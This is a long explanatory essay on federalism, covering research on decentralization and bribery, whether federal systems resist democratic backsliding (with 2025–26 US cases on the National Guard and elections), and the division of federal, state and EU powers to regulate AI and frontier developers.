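The result for tiers fits Shleifer and Vishny's theory, since a firm that deals with more levels of government probably meets more officials who can demand bribes. A firm in a country with six tiers, such as Uganda, was 32 percentage points less likely to report never paying bribes than a similar firm in a country with two, such as Slovenia. Bribery was also more frequent where lower levels of government employed a larger share of public workers.

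But a tier of government need not have any guaranteed authority of its own. Fan and colleagues counted any level with a publicly funded executive, a territory and a range of services to run, even if it only carried out orders from above. By this measure France, Germany, Britain and the United States all had four tiers, although only Germany and the United States are federations. A president who wants less bribery might therefore do better to abolish a layer of district offices than to weaken the states. The number of tiers made a significant difference only among the poorer half of the countries. In richer ones, courts and auditors may keep officials in check however many tiers there are.

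The result for revenue seems to support Weingast's argument that local governments treat business better when they keep more of the proceeds of growth. But bribery was also less frequent where the central government collected more, which suggests that any government with a larger stake in the economy may have a reason to protect it. Higher local revenue went with less frequent bribes, but not with smaller ones as a share of firms' sales. When Fan and colleagues instead measured decentralization by the local share of all public spending, as Fisman and Gatti had, they found no significant relationship with the frequency of bribery.

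Firms in countries with smaller local units tended to report more bribery, even though the threat of exit should be strongest there. This finding was not consistent across groups of countries. Fan and colleagues suggest that officials in a larger unit may coordinate their demands for bribes better, and that this may outweigh the restraining effect of competition between jurisdictions.

Local elections may have made no measurable difference because their effects offset one another. Voters can judge a mayor more directly than a distant minister, but they may know little about what the mayor does, care more about other issues, or face intimidation from local elites. National politicians may also have reasons to stop their appointees from stealing.

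### Which came first

Fan and colleagues warn that causation may run the other way, especially for revenue. Corruption may reduce revenue if officials spend their time collecting bribes instead of taxes, or if firms that pay bribes hide their income. Corrupt rulers may also create extra districts and offices, and therefore extra tiers, to give their supporters jobs.

One of their checks makes a hidden common cause somewhat less likely. If a general culture of dishonesty produced both elaborate government and frequent bribery, it should have affected judges too. But the number of tiers had no significant relationship with bribes to courts. More tiers did go with more frequent bribes for most services run by executive officials, most strongly for business licences and taxes. This check does not rule out reverse causation, since a ruler could add district offices without changing the courts.

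Olken and Barron's study is stronger on this point because the number of checkpoints fell for reasons that had nothing to do with bribes in North Sumatra. Olken and Barron could also compare the Meulaboh road with another road, on which most of the checkpoints in Aceh had already been removed before the study began. Few countries add or remove a level of government in a way that allows such a comparison, and countries that add or remove one often change much else at the same time.

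### A free press and competitive elections

Decentralization may reduce corruption only where someone monitors local officials. In 2010, the economists Christian Lessmann and Gunther Markwardt compared countries with different degrees of press freedom and found that decentralization was associated with less corruption where the press was free and more where it was not. They argue that decentralization brings power closer to people who can monitor it, but that this helps only if those people can find out about abuses and publicize them.

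Publicity seems to have had some effect in Aceh. In April 2006, Olken and Barron's project released its first results at a press conference, and the provincial newspaper led with the story for four days. About two weeks later, the number of checkpoints in Aceh fell by more than a quarter, and the police raided one that was collecting bribes. The size of the effect depends on how it is calculated, and the drop may partly reflect the recent departure of soldiers from the province.

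Karlström's *Decentralization, corruption, and the role of democracy* (2015) found a similar pattern across up to 72 countries. Fiscal and administrative decentralization were associated with less corruption in democracies and more in authoritarian countries, perhaps because local officials in a dictatorship gain control over money without facing independent newspapers or opposition candidates. Political decentralization had no consistent relationship with corruption.

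National parties may matter too. Ruben Enikolopov and Ekaterina Zhuravskaya reported in 2007 that in developing countries with older political parties, a larger local share of public revenue was associated with less perceived corruption on the World Bank's index, though not on Transparency International's. Like Riker, they looked to parties to explain how decentralization works. Local politicians who hope for a career in a lasting national party have a reputation to protect.

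These conditions are hard to separate. Countries with a free press also tend to be democratic and rich, and in a sample of 60 or 70 countries, few have one of these features without the others. A national press freedom score may also hide differences within a country. In some Argentine provinces, for example, local newspapers depend on the governor's money.

### Combining the studies

*The distribution of executive power and corruption*, a meta-analysis by Dawson, Schwenk and Xezonakis, combines estimates from many conflicting studies and examines why they differ. The version published in 2025 used more than 1,000 estimates from 71 studies of democracies over three decades, according to a summary titled *Why Presidential Systems Tend to Have More Corruption*.

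On average, fiscal decentralization was associated with lower corruption. Political decentralization had an average relationship with corruption close to zero in the paper's conference version, but was associated with slightly more corruption in the published version. Some of the disagreement in earlier research therefore seems to come from not distinguishing between the two types of decentralization. Presidential systems were more consistently associated with higher corruption, which suggests that the division of power within the national government may matter more for bribery than whether a country is a federation.

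The average may hide wide variation, since Dawson and colleagues found that results often depended on which countries and years a study covered and which other factors it controlled for. They also included only democracies, so their average for fiscal decentralization leaves out the authoritarian countries where Karlström found the opposite relationship.

Pooling studies reduces the influence of chance, but it cannot correct a mistake that most of them share. If many rely on experts' impressions, or mistake a result of corruption for its cause, the average will have the same problem. The choice of measure can even reverse a finding, as Bonanno and colleagues (2024) showed in a meta-analysis of corruption and the size of government. Fan and colleagues' link between local revenue and less frequent bribery was no longer significant when they used perception indexes, although the smaller number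 of observations may explain that.

There are also only about two dozen federations, and they are as different as Switzerland and Nigeria. The average difference between federations and unitary states is therefore weak evidence of what would happen if France gave its regions guaranteed powers. It hides differences within countries too, such as when officials in one state are honest but a firm in the next state has to bribe every official.

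Hajnal, Bartha and Martin (2025), in *Varieties of Corruption*, object that single-score indexes miss important differences between kinds of corruption. A country where drivers give cigarettes to soldiers could get the same score as one where a minister sells a mining concession to his cousin. Surveys of bribes paid by firms miss other abuses. Ferguson's fines, for instance, were part of the city's official budget, so a manager asked about irregular payments would have had no reason to mention them. A president could also take control of the national courts without changing the size of the bribe needed for a building permit.

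## Does federalism stop elected leaders from seizing power?

Madison imagined a national government seizing power with an army. Since the 1990s, most democracies that have become autocracies have changed more gradually. A leader wins a reasonably fair election, then takes control of the courts, the press and the bodies that run elections. Political scientists call this democratic backsliding. The drafters of Germany's 1949 constitution hoped that federalism would prevent it, because the Nazis had brought the German states under central control soon after taking office.

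### The record of 105 democracies

*Federalism and Democratic Backsliding in Comparative Perspective*, by Robert Kaufman, R. Daniel Kelemen and Burcu Kolcak, appears to be the first systematic comparison of how federal and unitary states have fared against elected leaders who try to seize power. It covers the 105 countries that were democracies for at least eight years in a row between 1974 and 2021. The data come from V-Dem, a research project in which experts score each country's elections, courts and liberties every year. A country counted as backsliding if its score fell well below its earlier peak and at least two other indexes also showed a decline.

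| | Federal | Unitary |
|---|---|---|
| Democracies | 18 | 87 |
| Experienced backsliding | 4 (22%) | 17 (20%) |
| Backsliders that became autocracies | 2 (50%) | 9 (53%) |

None of these differences is statistically significant. Backsliding was deeper and faster in the federations, but that too could be chance. Kaufman and colleagues also measured how much authority regions had, instead of sorting countries into federal and unitary, and again found no relationship.

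This sample is too small to rule out much. If we treat the 18 federations as a random sample, the underlying rate of backsliding among federations could plausibly be anywhere from about 6 to 48 per cent. Federalism might therefore cut the risk by two thirds or more than double it. The comparison of how backsliding ended is even weaker. Even if none of the four backsliding federations had become an autocracy, compared with nine of the 17 backsliding unitary states, the difference would not have been significant at the usual 5 per cent level, because chance alone would produce one as large about one time in ten.

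Federalism does not always stop elected leaders from seizing power, since Venezuela and India both became autocracies by this measure. Bednar has also objected that federations differ too much for a yes-or-no label to predict anything. Venezuela's states, for example, had far less power than Brazil's.

### Strong states outside the leader's control

Kaufman and colleagues argue that federalism can stop an aspiring autocrat if two conditions hold. The states need real power over areas such as courts, elections, police and public services, and enough of them must be run by opposition parties or by members of the leader's own party who are willing to defy him. How many is enough depends on the country's rules for elections and lawmaking. The four federations that experienced backsliding are the test cases.

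| Country and leader | What the states controlled | Who ran the states | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, Trump (2017–21) | Elections, their own courts and police | In 2020, Republicans 22, Democrats 15, divided 13 | Remained a democracy |
| Brazil, Bolsonaro (2019–23) | Police, their own courts, health and schools, but not elections | After the 2018 elections, Bolsonaro's allies 13, opposition 8, unaffiliated 6 | Remained a democracy |
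| Venezuela, Chávez and Maduro (from 1999) | Some health care and policing, with little money of their own | Opposition won only two in 2004 | Became an autocracy |
| India, Modi (from 2014) | Police and some economic policy, subject to strong central powers | Modi's party and its partners 21 of 29 by 2018 | Became an autocracy by 2019, on V-Dem's scores |

In the United States, control of elections mattered most. Republicans fully controlled states with only 219 of the 270 electoral votes needed to win, so Trump could not have overturned the 2020 result through those states alone. Democrats held enough power in Michigan, Wisconsin and Nevada to block an attempt there, and in Georgia an official of his own party refused to help him. Trump and his allies also lost 61 of their 62 election lawsuits, most of them in state courts. Even judges with known Republican ties rejected his claims nearly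 two thirds of the time.

Brazil's governors used their powers over health and the police. Most of them imposed Covid-19 restrictions that President Bolsonaro opposed, and the governors of São Paulo and Rio de Janeiro, who had been his allies, broke with him. In 2021, when state police officers were joining rallies for him, 25 of the 27 governors promised to keep the police within the law.

But a national court runs Brazil's elections, and national judges quickly confirmed Bolsonaro's narrow defeat in 2022. Kaufman and colleagues reply that he would have needed a disciplined majority in Congress to take over that court. He never had one, because Brazil's many parties depend on local politicians and local interests. This is plausible, but it means that fragmented parties protected the court more than the states did, and a unitary country can have fragmented parties too.

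Venezuelans began electing their governors only in 1989, and the job carried little power. Opposition governors used it mainly as a base for running against Chávez, and they lost. The national government supplied almost all the states' money and controlled the courts, the electoral council and a National Guard of about 33,000 officers. The police forces under opposition governors were much weaker than the Guard. Chávez's majority in the legislature enlarged the Supreme Court from 20 judges to 32, and in 2008 the electoral council disqualified more than 300 opposition candidates.

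Indian states put up more resistance. Several refused to carry out a citizenship law that critics consider discriminatory towards Muslims. When Modi's government suspended two opposition state governments in 2016, the Supreme Court reversed both decisions. But his party, the BJP, went from governing five states in 2013 to 21 in 2018, alone or in coalition. In 2019 the central government stripped Jammu and Kashmir, the only state with a Muslim majority, of its statehood. Scholars disagree about whether India is still a democracy. In 2024 the BJP lost its majority in the national parliament.

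These cases fit the theory, but they can't show that both conditions are necessary, because none met only one. The United States and Brazil largely met both, while Venezuela and India met neither. None of the four had strong states controlled by the leader's allies, or weak states mostly controlled by the opposition.

The conditions are also partly caused by the outcome they are supposed to explain, since Chávez and Modi won control of states and weakened state governments as their own power grew. A simpler explanation may be that Chávez and Modi were popular enough to keep winning national elections, while Trump and Bolsonaro each lost after one term.

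### How parties change a governor's motives

National parties make governors less likely than Madison expected to defend their states' powers. As Jessica Bulman-Pozen argued in *Partisan Federalism*, American states check the federal government mainly when the president's opponents run them.

Polarization makes resistance within the president's party even less likely, a point Kaufman and colleagues take from Bednar (2021). Suppose a Republican governor believes a Republican president has given an unlawful order. If many voters switch between parties, the governor may gain support by resisting. But if almost all voters stay with their party, a governor who resists wins over few Democrats and may lose the next Republican primary.

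State elections have also become more national. *Map shows Democratic governors' dramatic surge amid GOP wipeout* (Gooding, 2026) quotes a Newsweek interview with the political scientist Ryan Carlin, who says that voters now blame governors for inflation caused by war and tariffs. He thinks the decline of local news is partly responsible. If state elections follow the president's popularity, a popular president will face fewer hostile governors. The states would then be least able to resist a leader when he has the most public support for overreaching, as happened in India after 2014.

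### Slowing a takeover or stopping it

Landau, Wiseman and Wiseman (2020), in *Federalism for the Worst Case*, are more optimistic about American federalism because a president can fire a cabinet secretary but can't appoint or remove a state judge, a county sheriff or a state election official, even in an emergency. Under the anti-commandeering doctrine, a line of Supreme Court rulings, the federal government also can't order state officials to carry out its programmes. Leaders who dismantle democracies usually target courts, police and election offices. In the United States, most of these belong to states and localities, so a president would have to capture them in many places at once.

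Landau and colleagues think that a president determined to seize power would probably succeed in the end if he had enough support in Congress, but that the delay caused by federalism might give the opposition time to regroup or last until he lost an election. They also accept that state control of elections helped white southerners keep Black citizens from voting.

Gardner (2026), in *Can Federalism Protect Subnational Liberal Democracy from Central Authoritarianism?*, finds little reason to expect federalism to protect regional democracy in the long term. When regions and the centre disagree about democracy itself, he expects their conflicts to escalate. Regional governments often resist, but authoritarian central governments tend to punish and suppress them for it. He argues that the most likely result is competitive authoritarianism, in which elections continue but the ruling party makes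 it very hard for opponents to win. He expects this in federal and unitary states alike, though he says firm conclusions need more research.

Both accounts accept that a central government with enough time can wear the states down, so they disagree less than they seem to. How much delay helps depends on whether elections or term limits weaken the leader in the meantime. Americans elect the House of Representatives every two years, and a president can win only two terms, so the states may need to hold out for only a year or two. Delay would have helped Venezuela's opposition less, because Chávez kept winning elections and abolished his own term limit in 2009.

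### The National Guard

Huq and Clopton (2026), in *Agonistic Federalism*, argue that relations between the federal government and the states changed abruptly after Trump returned to office in January 2025. They call federalism "agonistic" when each side tries to take away the other's power to decide, and uses its legal powers with little regard for precedent or custom. They point to three federal tactics: using joint programmes as leverage, withdrawing services that states rely on (such as weather forecasting), and treating policy disputes as crimes. Both disclose that they have advised state and local governments.

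The sharpest conflict was over the National Guard. One federal law lets the president take command of it from a governor during an invasion or a rebellion, or when he cannot enforce federal law "with the regular forces". The States United Democracy Center, which supports the states in court, follows the resulting cases in its *Backgrounder*.

In June 2025 Trump sent California's National Guard to protests against immigration raids in Los Angeles, over Governor Gavin Newsom's objections. A federal appeals court held that judges could review this decision, but found at a preliminary stage that Trump had sufficient grounds for it. On 4 October the administration gave Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois two hours to mobilize 300 Guard members himself. Pritzker refused, and Trump took control of them. A federal judge blocked the deployment within days.

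On 23 December the Supreme Court declined to lift that block. The majority thought "regular forces" probably meant the professional military, and that the administration had not identified any law allowing the military to enforce the law in Illinois. By early January the governors of California and Oregon had regained control of their National Guards.

The administration's argument deserves weight, because immigration law is federal and a governor who dislikes it should not be able to prevent its enforcement. Eisenhower was right to take command of the Arkansas Guard in Little Rock over the governor's objections. The Illinois judge accepted that some people had assaulted federal agents, but she found the administration's sworn statements unreliable. Two statements cited the arrests of people carrying weapons and assaulting agents but did not mention that grand juries had refused to indict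 at least three of them. She also found that the authorities had quickly brought the disturbances under control.

The Supreme Court's order was preliminary and concerned only one law. The Court did not rule on the Insurrection Act, which Eisenhower used and which gives presidents broader power to send troops into a state.

Two other deployments show how much depended on a place's legal status and the governor's party. In Washington, D.C., an appeals court let the soldiers stay while a lawsuit continued, noting that the capital is not a state. The army later extended the deployment through the end of 2026. In Memphis, Tennessee's Republican governor supported a deployment that local officials opposed.

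In 2025, seven Republican governors sent more than 1,300 of their states' National Guard members to Washington at Trump's request, although Vermont's Republican governor declined. Texas Guard members, under federal command, went to Illinois. Many governors thus helped the central government, whereas Madison had expected them to unite against it if it overreached.

### Minneapolis

The ruling on the Guard gave states no control over federal civilian officers. In January 2026, federal immigration agents in Minneapolis shot and killed two American citizens, Renee Good and Alex Pretti, who had been observing their operations. Federal officials quickly called both domestic terrorists, and Huq and Clopton write that the officials seem to have had no evidence for this. Federal agencies then kept state and local authorities from investigating whether the agents had committed a crime.

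Federal officers have some immunity from state prosecution for actions their duties reasonably require. Without it, Mississippi could have prosecuted the federal examiners who registered Black voters in the 1960s. But a court can apply that immunity after an investigation, so the federal government can hardly justify preventing one by arguing that its officers need protection from local authorities who oppose their work.

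Minnesota controlled its own police, so it could refuse to help with the operation, but it could not keep federal agents out. Strong state powers are a much better defence against a president who needs the states' cooperation than against one who has enough officers of his own.

### Money

A central government can also punish a state by withholding money. In 2025 the US Department of Agriculture froze money that helped feed poor children in Maine because the state allowed transgender girls to compete in girls' sports. The administration argued that Maine's policy broke the federal ban on sex discrimination in education. Trump also demanded an apology from Maine's governor. Maine sued, and a federal judge ordered the department to release the money, finding that it had probably skipped the steps the law requires before cutting off funds. The department settled soon afterwards.

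The federal government has used the same kind of threat to protect rights, most importantly when it cut off funds to segregated schools. But the Civil Rights Act of 1964 required an agency to hold a hearing first, and allowed it to stop money only for the programme in which it had found discrimination. That second limit is relevant to Maine, because its school meals had nothing to do with its athletics rules.

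In *The war over federalism*, Gale and West (2025) calculate that New York pays $89 billion more in federal taxes than it receives in federal grants, and California pays $78 billion more. Some Democratic state leaders have suggested withholding federal taxes in protest, which they call "soft secession". This would be hard because people and companies pay most federal taxes directly to Washington, as the framers of the Constitution intended. A state government could withhold little more than the federal taxes it collects from its own employees' pay.

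*Can federalism constrain authoritarianism?*, a blog summary of Gardner's article, concludes that state governments that depend mostly on discretionary grants from the centre are badly placed to resist it, whatever their formal powers. Huq and Clopton expect the states to increasingly retaliate in kind, and worry that the conflict could become violent or lead some states to try to leave.

### Control of elections

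Under the Constitution, the states run elections, though Congress may change the rules for congressional ones. The president has no such power of his own. Before the midterm elections of November 2026, the Justice Department tried to influence which ballots the states counted.

In October the Justice Department sued to stop California from counting more than 20,000 ballots, according to *Inside the DOJ's Unlawful Push to Interfere in the 2026 Midterm Elections* by Campaign Legal Center, which opposed the suit in court. *Trump DOJ considers suing more states to control ballot counting* (Rivas, 2026) reports that the department also considered suing other states to make them investigate alleged noncitizens on their voter rolls. The administration said it was trying to stop noncitizens from voting, which is a crime in federal elections, and federal law does require states to maintain accurate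 voter lists. Democrats and voting-rights groups called its actions election interference.

On 29 October a federal judge gave the Justice Department a choice between naming every state where it had asked officials to set aside ballots or not count them, and promising not to direct officials to refuse ballots, according to News From The States' *In a blizzard of lawsuits, Trump's DOJ battles across the US* (2026). The department lost several more cases over the last weekend before the vote (News From The States, *As a potential Democratic wave looms, Trump's DOJ angles for last-minute power*, 2026).

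Federal judges made many of these decisions, so the outcome was not due to federalism alone. But the Justice Department had to persuade, threaten or sue election officials whom the president could not dismiss. If a national office under his control had run the election, he could have given it orders.

State control also gave the president's allies an opportunity. In 2025, at Trump's urging, Texas redrew its congressional districts to gain five Republican seats. Gale and West note that this prompted California and other Democratic states to prepare partisan maps of their own.

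### After the November 2026 elections

Democrats won control of Congress (ABC News, *Democrats flip statehouses in midterm wave*, 2026). *America's Newest Governors* (Gould, 2026), published by the anti-Trump Lincoln Project, reports an estimated Democratic lead of 14 points in the national vote. With a margin that wide, a dispute over 20,000 ballots could hardly have changed who won Congress. The election was therefore an easier test of state control than 2020, when a few close states decided the presidency.

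Democrats also took six governorships from Republicans, including those of Texas, Georgia and Ohio. They will hold 30 of the 50, according to Easley's *Democratic Governors To Neutralize Trump And Do What Americans Want* (2026), a partisan newsletter. Before the election, Republicans controlled 28 state legislatures and Democrats 18. A week later, Democrats controlled 24 and Republicans 22, with two states undecided, according to Fox News figures in Political Wire's *Democrats Flip State Legislatures* (2026).

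Many more states will therefore be outside the president's control in 2027, and he will also lose the friendly Congress that Landau and colleagues thought a successful takeover would need. But opposition governors do not always resist. In *Blue State Governors Are Rolling Over for Trump's FBI*, an article in the left-leaning New Republic, Boguslaw (2026) criticized Democratic governors for doing too little about what he regards as federal attacks on political speech.

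The National Guard deployment in Washington will be an early test. Five of the states that elected Democrats to replace Republican governors have troops there, and *Will newly-elected Democratic governors recall their National Guard troops from D.C.?* (Lonsdorf, 2026) reports growing calls to withdraw them. The states that sent troops in 2025 kept command of them. If that is still true when the new governors take office in January, they can bring their troops home without asking a court or the president.

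## Who may regulate AI: national and regional powers

A US state law on artificial intelligence (AI) survives only if federal law leaves room for it. Under the Constitution, a valid federal law overrides any state law that conflicts with it, which lawyers call preemption. Congress can use preemption to set a floor that states may exceed but not go below, as it does with the minimum wage. It can also set a ceiling that states may not exceed, or forbid them to regulate a subject at all.

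A federal government that opposes state AI laws has three main ways to challenge them. Congress can override them by statute, which is the only way to remove them all at once. The Justice Department can ask a court to strike down a law, for example because it burdens trade between states or violates free speech, but a lawsuit usually deals with one law at a time. Federal agencies can withhold grants from states that keep such laws, though a state can keep its law if it is willing to forgo the money.

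### The moratorium and the executive order

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states and cities from enforcing most laws aimed specifically at AI for ten years. Hung (2026) considers how this clause, Section 43201(c), would have affected cities such as Portland that had made their own rules. According to the Institute for Law & AI, a research group, the clause would have replaced the state laws with essentially nothing. Senators first turned the ban into a condition for receiving broadband money and then, on 1 July, voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

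Madison expected the states to unite when the federal government threatened their powers, and many did so against the moratorium. Seventeen Republican governors opposed it, even though it was part of a bill that a Republican president was urging Congress to pass. The moratorium threatened laws in both Republican and Democratic states, including Tennessee's law protecting musicians from AI copies of their voices.

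An attempt to put a similar ban into the annual defence bill also failed. On 11 December 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14365. A president can't cancel state laws by decree, so the order told the Attorney General to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws. It told the Commerce Department to list the laws it considered onerous and deny some broadband money to the states that had them. It also asked for a draft federal statute that would leave in place state laws on child safety and on a state's own use of AI. Farnsworth reports that members of Congress called the order an "end-run" around the legislative process.

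### What the states have passed

The order criticized the "patchwork" of state rules. Farnsworth reports that state legislators introduced 1,208 AI bills in 2025, but only 145 (about 12 per cent) became law. Many of the bills concerned particular uses of AI, such as hiring or faked videos.

A few state laws regulate frontier developers, the companies that train the most advanced models. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest of them to publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. California can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, but SB 53 doesn't let it block a model. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, has similar rules but allows only 72 hours for incident reports. Illinois passed a third such law, SB 315, in 2026.

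No fines under any of these laws are publicly known so far. The laws may still have influenced companies that wanted to avoid fines, but that influence is hard to measure.

### The bills before Congress

The Carnegie Endowment (2025) finds that major preemption laws have usually been bipartisan. They tend to pass when companies fear a growing number of state rules more than a single federal one, which gives supporters of regulation bargaining power. The Institute for Law & AI likewise expected that any new moratorium would need to be paired with a substantive federal policy.

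Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, tried such a bargain in June 2026 with a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), from Trahan's office, describes the draft as federalizing the three frontier laws while preempting others, such as a California law that requires developers to summarize their training data. The difference is small for the states because, as DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) points out, the draft could preempt the frontier laws too.

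In July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, with two more Republicans and two more Democrats. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists it as pending in committee. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, meanwhile circulated its own bill, which Politico published on 16 October. According to Stanciuc's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), safety advocates attacked Anthropic's bill as weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

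| Proposal | State laws it would override | Federal rules in their place | Who could stop a dangerous model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moratorium (2025) | Most laws specific to AI, for ten years | Almost none | Nobody new |
| Great American AI Act (June 2026 draft) | Laws on developing AI models, for three years | Safety plans, audits, incident reports and licensed evaluators | A court, if the developer broke the rules |
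| FRONTIER Act (July 2026) | Laws on frontier developers' transparency, audits and incident reports | Much the same, with the heaviest duties on the largest companies | The Secretary of Commerce, subject to review by a court |
| Anthropic's draft (October 2026) | Laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reports | Evaluators who register but need no licence | A federal court, if the Commerce Department proved an imminent risk |

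Anthropic told legislators that its wording on preemption was "not precise enough" and that it would rewrite it. Its head of federal affairs, quoted in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (2026), said the draft did not include everything the company wanted in law. In late November its chief executive, Amodei, published principles for frontier legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). According to Parekh's *AI* (2026), Amodei wants federal law to be mainly a floor, with states free to go further in most areas. This position is hard to reconcile with the draft, which would have removed state rules on three of the main subjects of SB 53 and the RAISE Act.

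Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating a bill that would let the federal government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws. They had not published any text when Stan (2026) described the talks in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. Even in the new Democratic Congress, a bill will need Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto.

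### Several enforcers of one rule

Rep. Lori Trahan's office argued that under the June draft the federal government would not be "a single point of failure", because state attorneys general could also enforce the national rules. The FRONTIER Act keeps this idea, and state attorneys general who opt in would receive companies' reports and could seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day, according to the office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026).

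This would help if a company broke a clear rule and the Justice Department did nothing, but much less if the federal government made the rules too weak. An official appointed by the Secretary of Commerce would write the detailed requirements and license the evaluators, and only the Secretary could order a company to stop using a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. If a president told the Secretary to leave a favoured company alone, California could still sue over a missing report, but it couldn't stop the model or pass a stricter reporting law.

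### The case for state regulators

Supporters of state laws often quote Justice Louis Brandeis, who wrote in 1932 that a state could "serve as a laboratory" without risk to the rest of the country. The law professor Neil Richards told Congress in 2025 that if it had banned states from regulating the internet, companies would have no duty to tell customers about data breaches. The federal drafts on AI already lend this view some support, because they borrow heavily from SB 53 and the RAISE Act.

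A state can also abandon an experiment in AI regulation, as Colorado did. Its law against algorithmic discrimination was one of the first broad state AI laws. The state had already repealed it when a federal proposal singled it out in July 2026, according to *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026). If the law was a mistake, no other state had to undo it, because it was only Colorado's law.

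States can also act while Congress is deadlocked. Congress had still not passed a general law on frontier models by early December 2026, nearly a year after SB 53 took effect.

Another argument is that a second regulator can act if the first is captured, meaning it serves the companies it should supervise. Weinberg adds in *A "patchwork" of AI laws is a feature, not a bug* that independent regulators working in parallel will notice things a single one would miss. There is some evidence that states can constrain AI companies when the federal government does not.

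The clearest recent example is Minnesota's ban on "nudification" tools, which add realistic intimate body parts to pictures of people. The ban took effect on 1 August 2026, with penalties of $500,000 per violation. Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block it, and *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Justice Department backed the company. On 4 September a federal judge refused to suspend the law. Law360's *Musk's XAI Can't Block Minn. Ban On Image 'Nudification'* quotes his finding "without hesitation" that the balance of interests favoured the state, but AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* attributes the ruling mainly to the company's delay in suing and its failure to show irreparable harm. The ruling did not settle whether the ban violates free speech, and xAI has appealed.

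State officials had already influenced how OpenAI governs itself. In May 2025, after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, the company dropped a plan to end its nonprofit parent's control. In October the attorneys general allowed a revised plan to go ahead, with conditions on safety oversight. They relied on general charity and corporate law, which the FRONTIER Act would leave in place. States would therefore keep some influence over AI companies even if Congress overrode their AI laws.

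No known state AI law constrains the federal government. One is unlikely, because the Supreme Court has long held that states may not regulate federal operations directly. If a president used AI to monitor his critics, a state could refuse to share its data and could sue him under federal law or the Constitution, but it couldn't apply its own AI law to his agencies.

### The case for one national rule

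A company that operates in every state may have to follow fifty sets of rules. The policy analyst Matthew Mittelsteadt argues in Reason, a libertarian magazine, that fifty state transparency laws would be burdensome and could "actually make models less legible". That is plausible if each state requires different facts in a different form. But different duties conflict only if one state requires what another forbids. A company that reports an incident within 72 hours to satisfy New York will also meet California's usual 15-day limit. The Carnegie Endowment finds that diverging state laws are not usually enough to justify federal preemption. It says the industry must also be a national market, in which economies of scale outweigh the benefits of local choice. Frontier AI probably meets that condition better than most industries, since a company can sell the same model in every state.

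A large state can influence AI development beyond its borders. If a developer changes how it tests a model to satisfy California, the change also affects people in Ohio, who have no vote in California. Courts might not prevent this. In 2023 the Supreme Court upheld a California law on the living conditions of pigs, even though nearly all the pork sold there came from other states. Critics of SB 53 can fairly object that Californians are making a national decision. The objection is weaker when a rule only requires companies to publish information, since Ohioans can use or ignore it.

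Harms that cross borders are a stronger reason for national rules. A model trained in Texas could help someone make a biological weapon that endangers every state. Because Texas would bear only part of that harm, it may choose weaker rules than the other states need. States also lack the intelligence services and diplomats needed to deal with foreign developers. This argument supports a federal minimum, but it doesn't by itself show that California should be barred from requiring more.

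The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that the June draft depended on evaluation methods and certified assessors that did not yet exist. If Congress overrides state laws before those methods and assessors are ready, both levels of government may temporarily lack working rules. The FRONTIER Act allows 180 days just to write its main regulations. Congress could avoid such a gap by leaving each state law in force until its federal replacement is working.

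### The European Union

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 divides enforcement between the European Commission and the member states. The Commission supervises general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, while national authorities supervise most other AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents from a model's provider, test the model, and order the provider to restrict or withdraw it. It can also fine the provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.

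The member states gave up more lawmaking power than the American states have so far. Member states may not add their own restrictions on AI systems unless the Act allows it. A national authority worried about a general-purpose model can ask the Commission to act, but the Act gives it no power to discipline the provider. The FRONTIER Act would leave American states more independence in enforcement, since their attorneys general could sue without federal approval.

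European law also limits what national governments may do with AI, although it has not always stopped them. In March 2025 Hungary passed a law letting police use facial recognition to identify people at banned gatherings, including the Budapest Pride march. Critics argued that the law broke the AI Act's restrictions on police use of the technology. Those restrictions already applied when the march took place in June, but the Act's penalties did not apply until August.

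The best European example of a national regulator constraining an AI company predates the Act. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, and the company blocked access to ChatGPT in Italy. It restored the service about four weeks later, after adding privacy notices, age checks, and a way for people to object to their data being used in training. Italy could act alone because OpenAI had no European headquarters at the time. The company has since opened one in Ireland, so the Irish regulator now normally takes the lead under EU data protection law.

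## One centre or several for advanced AI

Governments can influence how many organizations build the most capable AI systems and how those organizations behave. They could merge all development into one project, run by one country or jointly by several. They could leave it to a few competing companies. Or they could encourage open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights, which are the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run such a model and remove its safeguards, and the developer can't recall the weights after publishing them.

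Most of the debate concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) defines as AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can. Supporters of a single project mostly worry about what rivals would do in a race to build AGI, while opponents worry about what AGI's owner would do if it had no rivals.

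### Who has the most capable systems

In late 2026, a few American companies lead in advanced AI. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports on a suit that treats those four as the leading developers, and *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) judged in September that Anthropic was winning. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called China "second only to the United States in AI capabilities" in an essay quoted in *Behind the Curtain* (Axios, 2026). The best open-weight models are mostly Chinese and trail the leading models by some months.

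The same essay warns that AI companies are themselves a risk, because they control large data centres, have the most expertise and may be able to influence many millions of users. But they depend on a few suppliers. Nvidia designs most of the advanced chips, TSMC in Taiwan makes them, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits.

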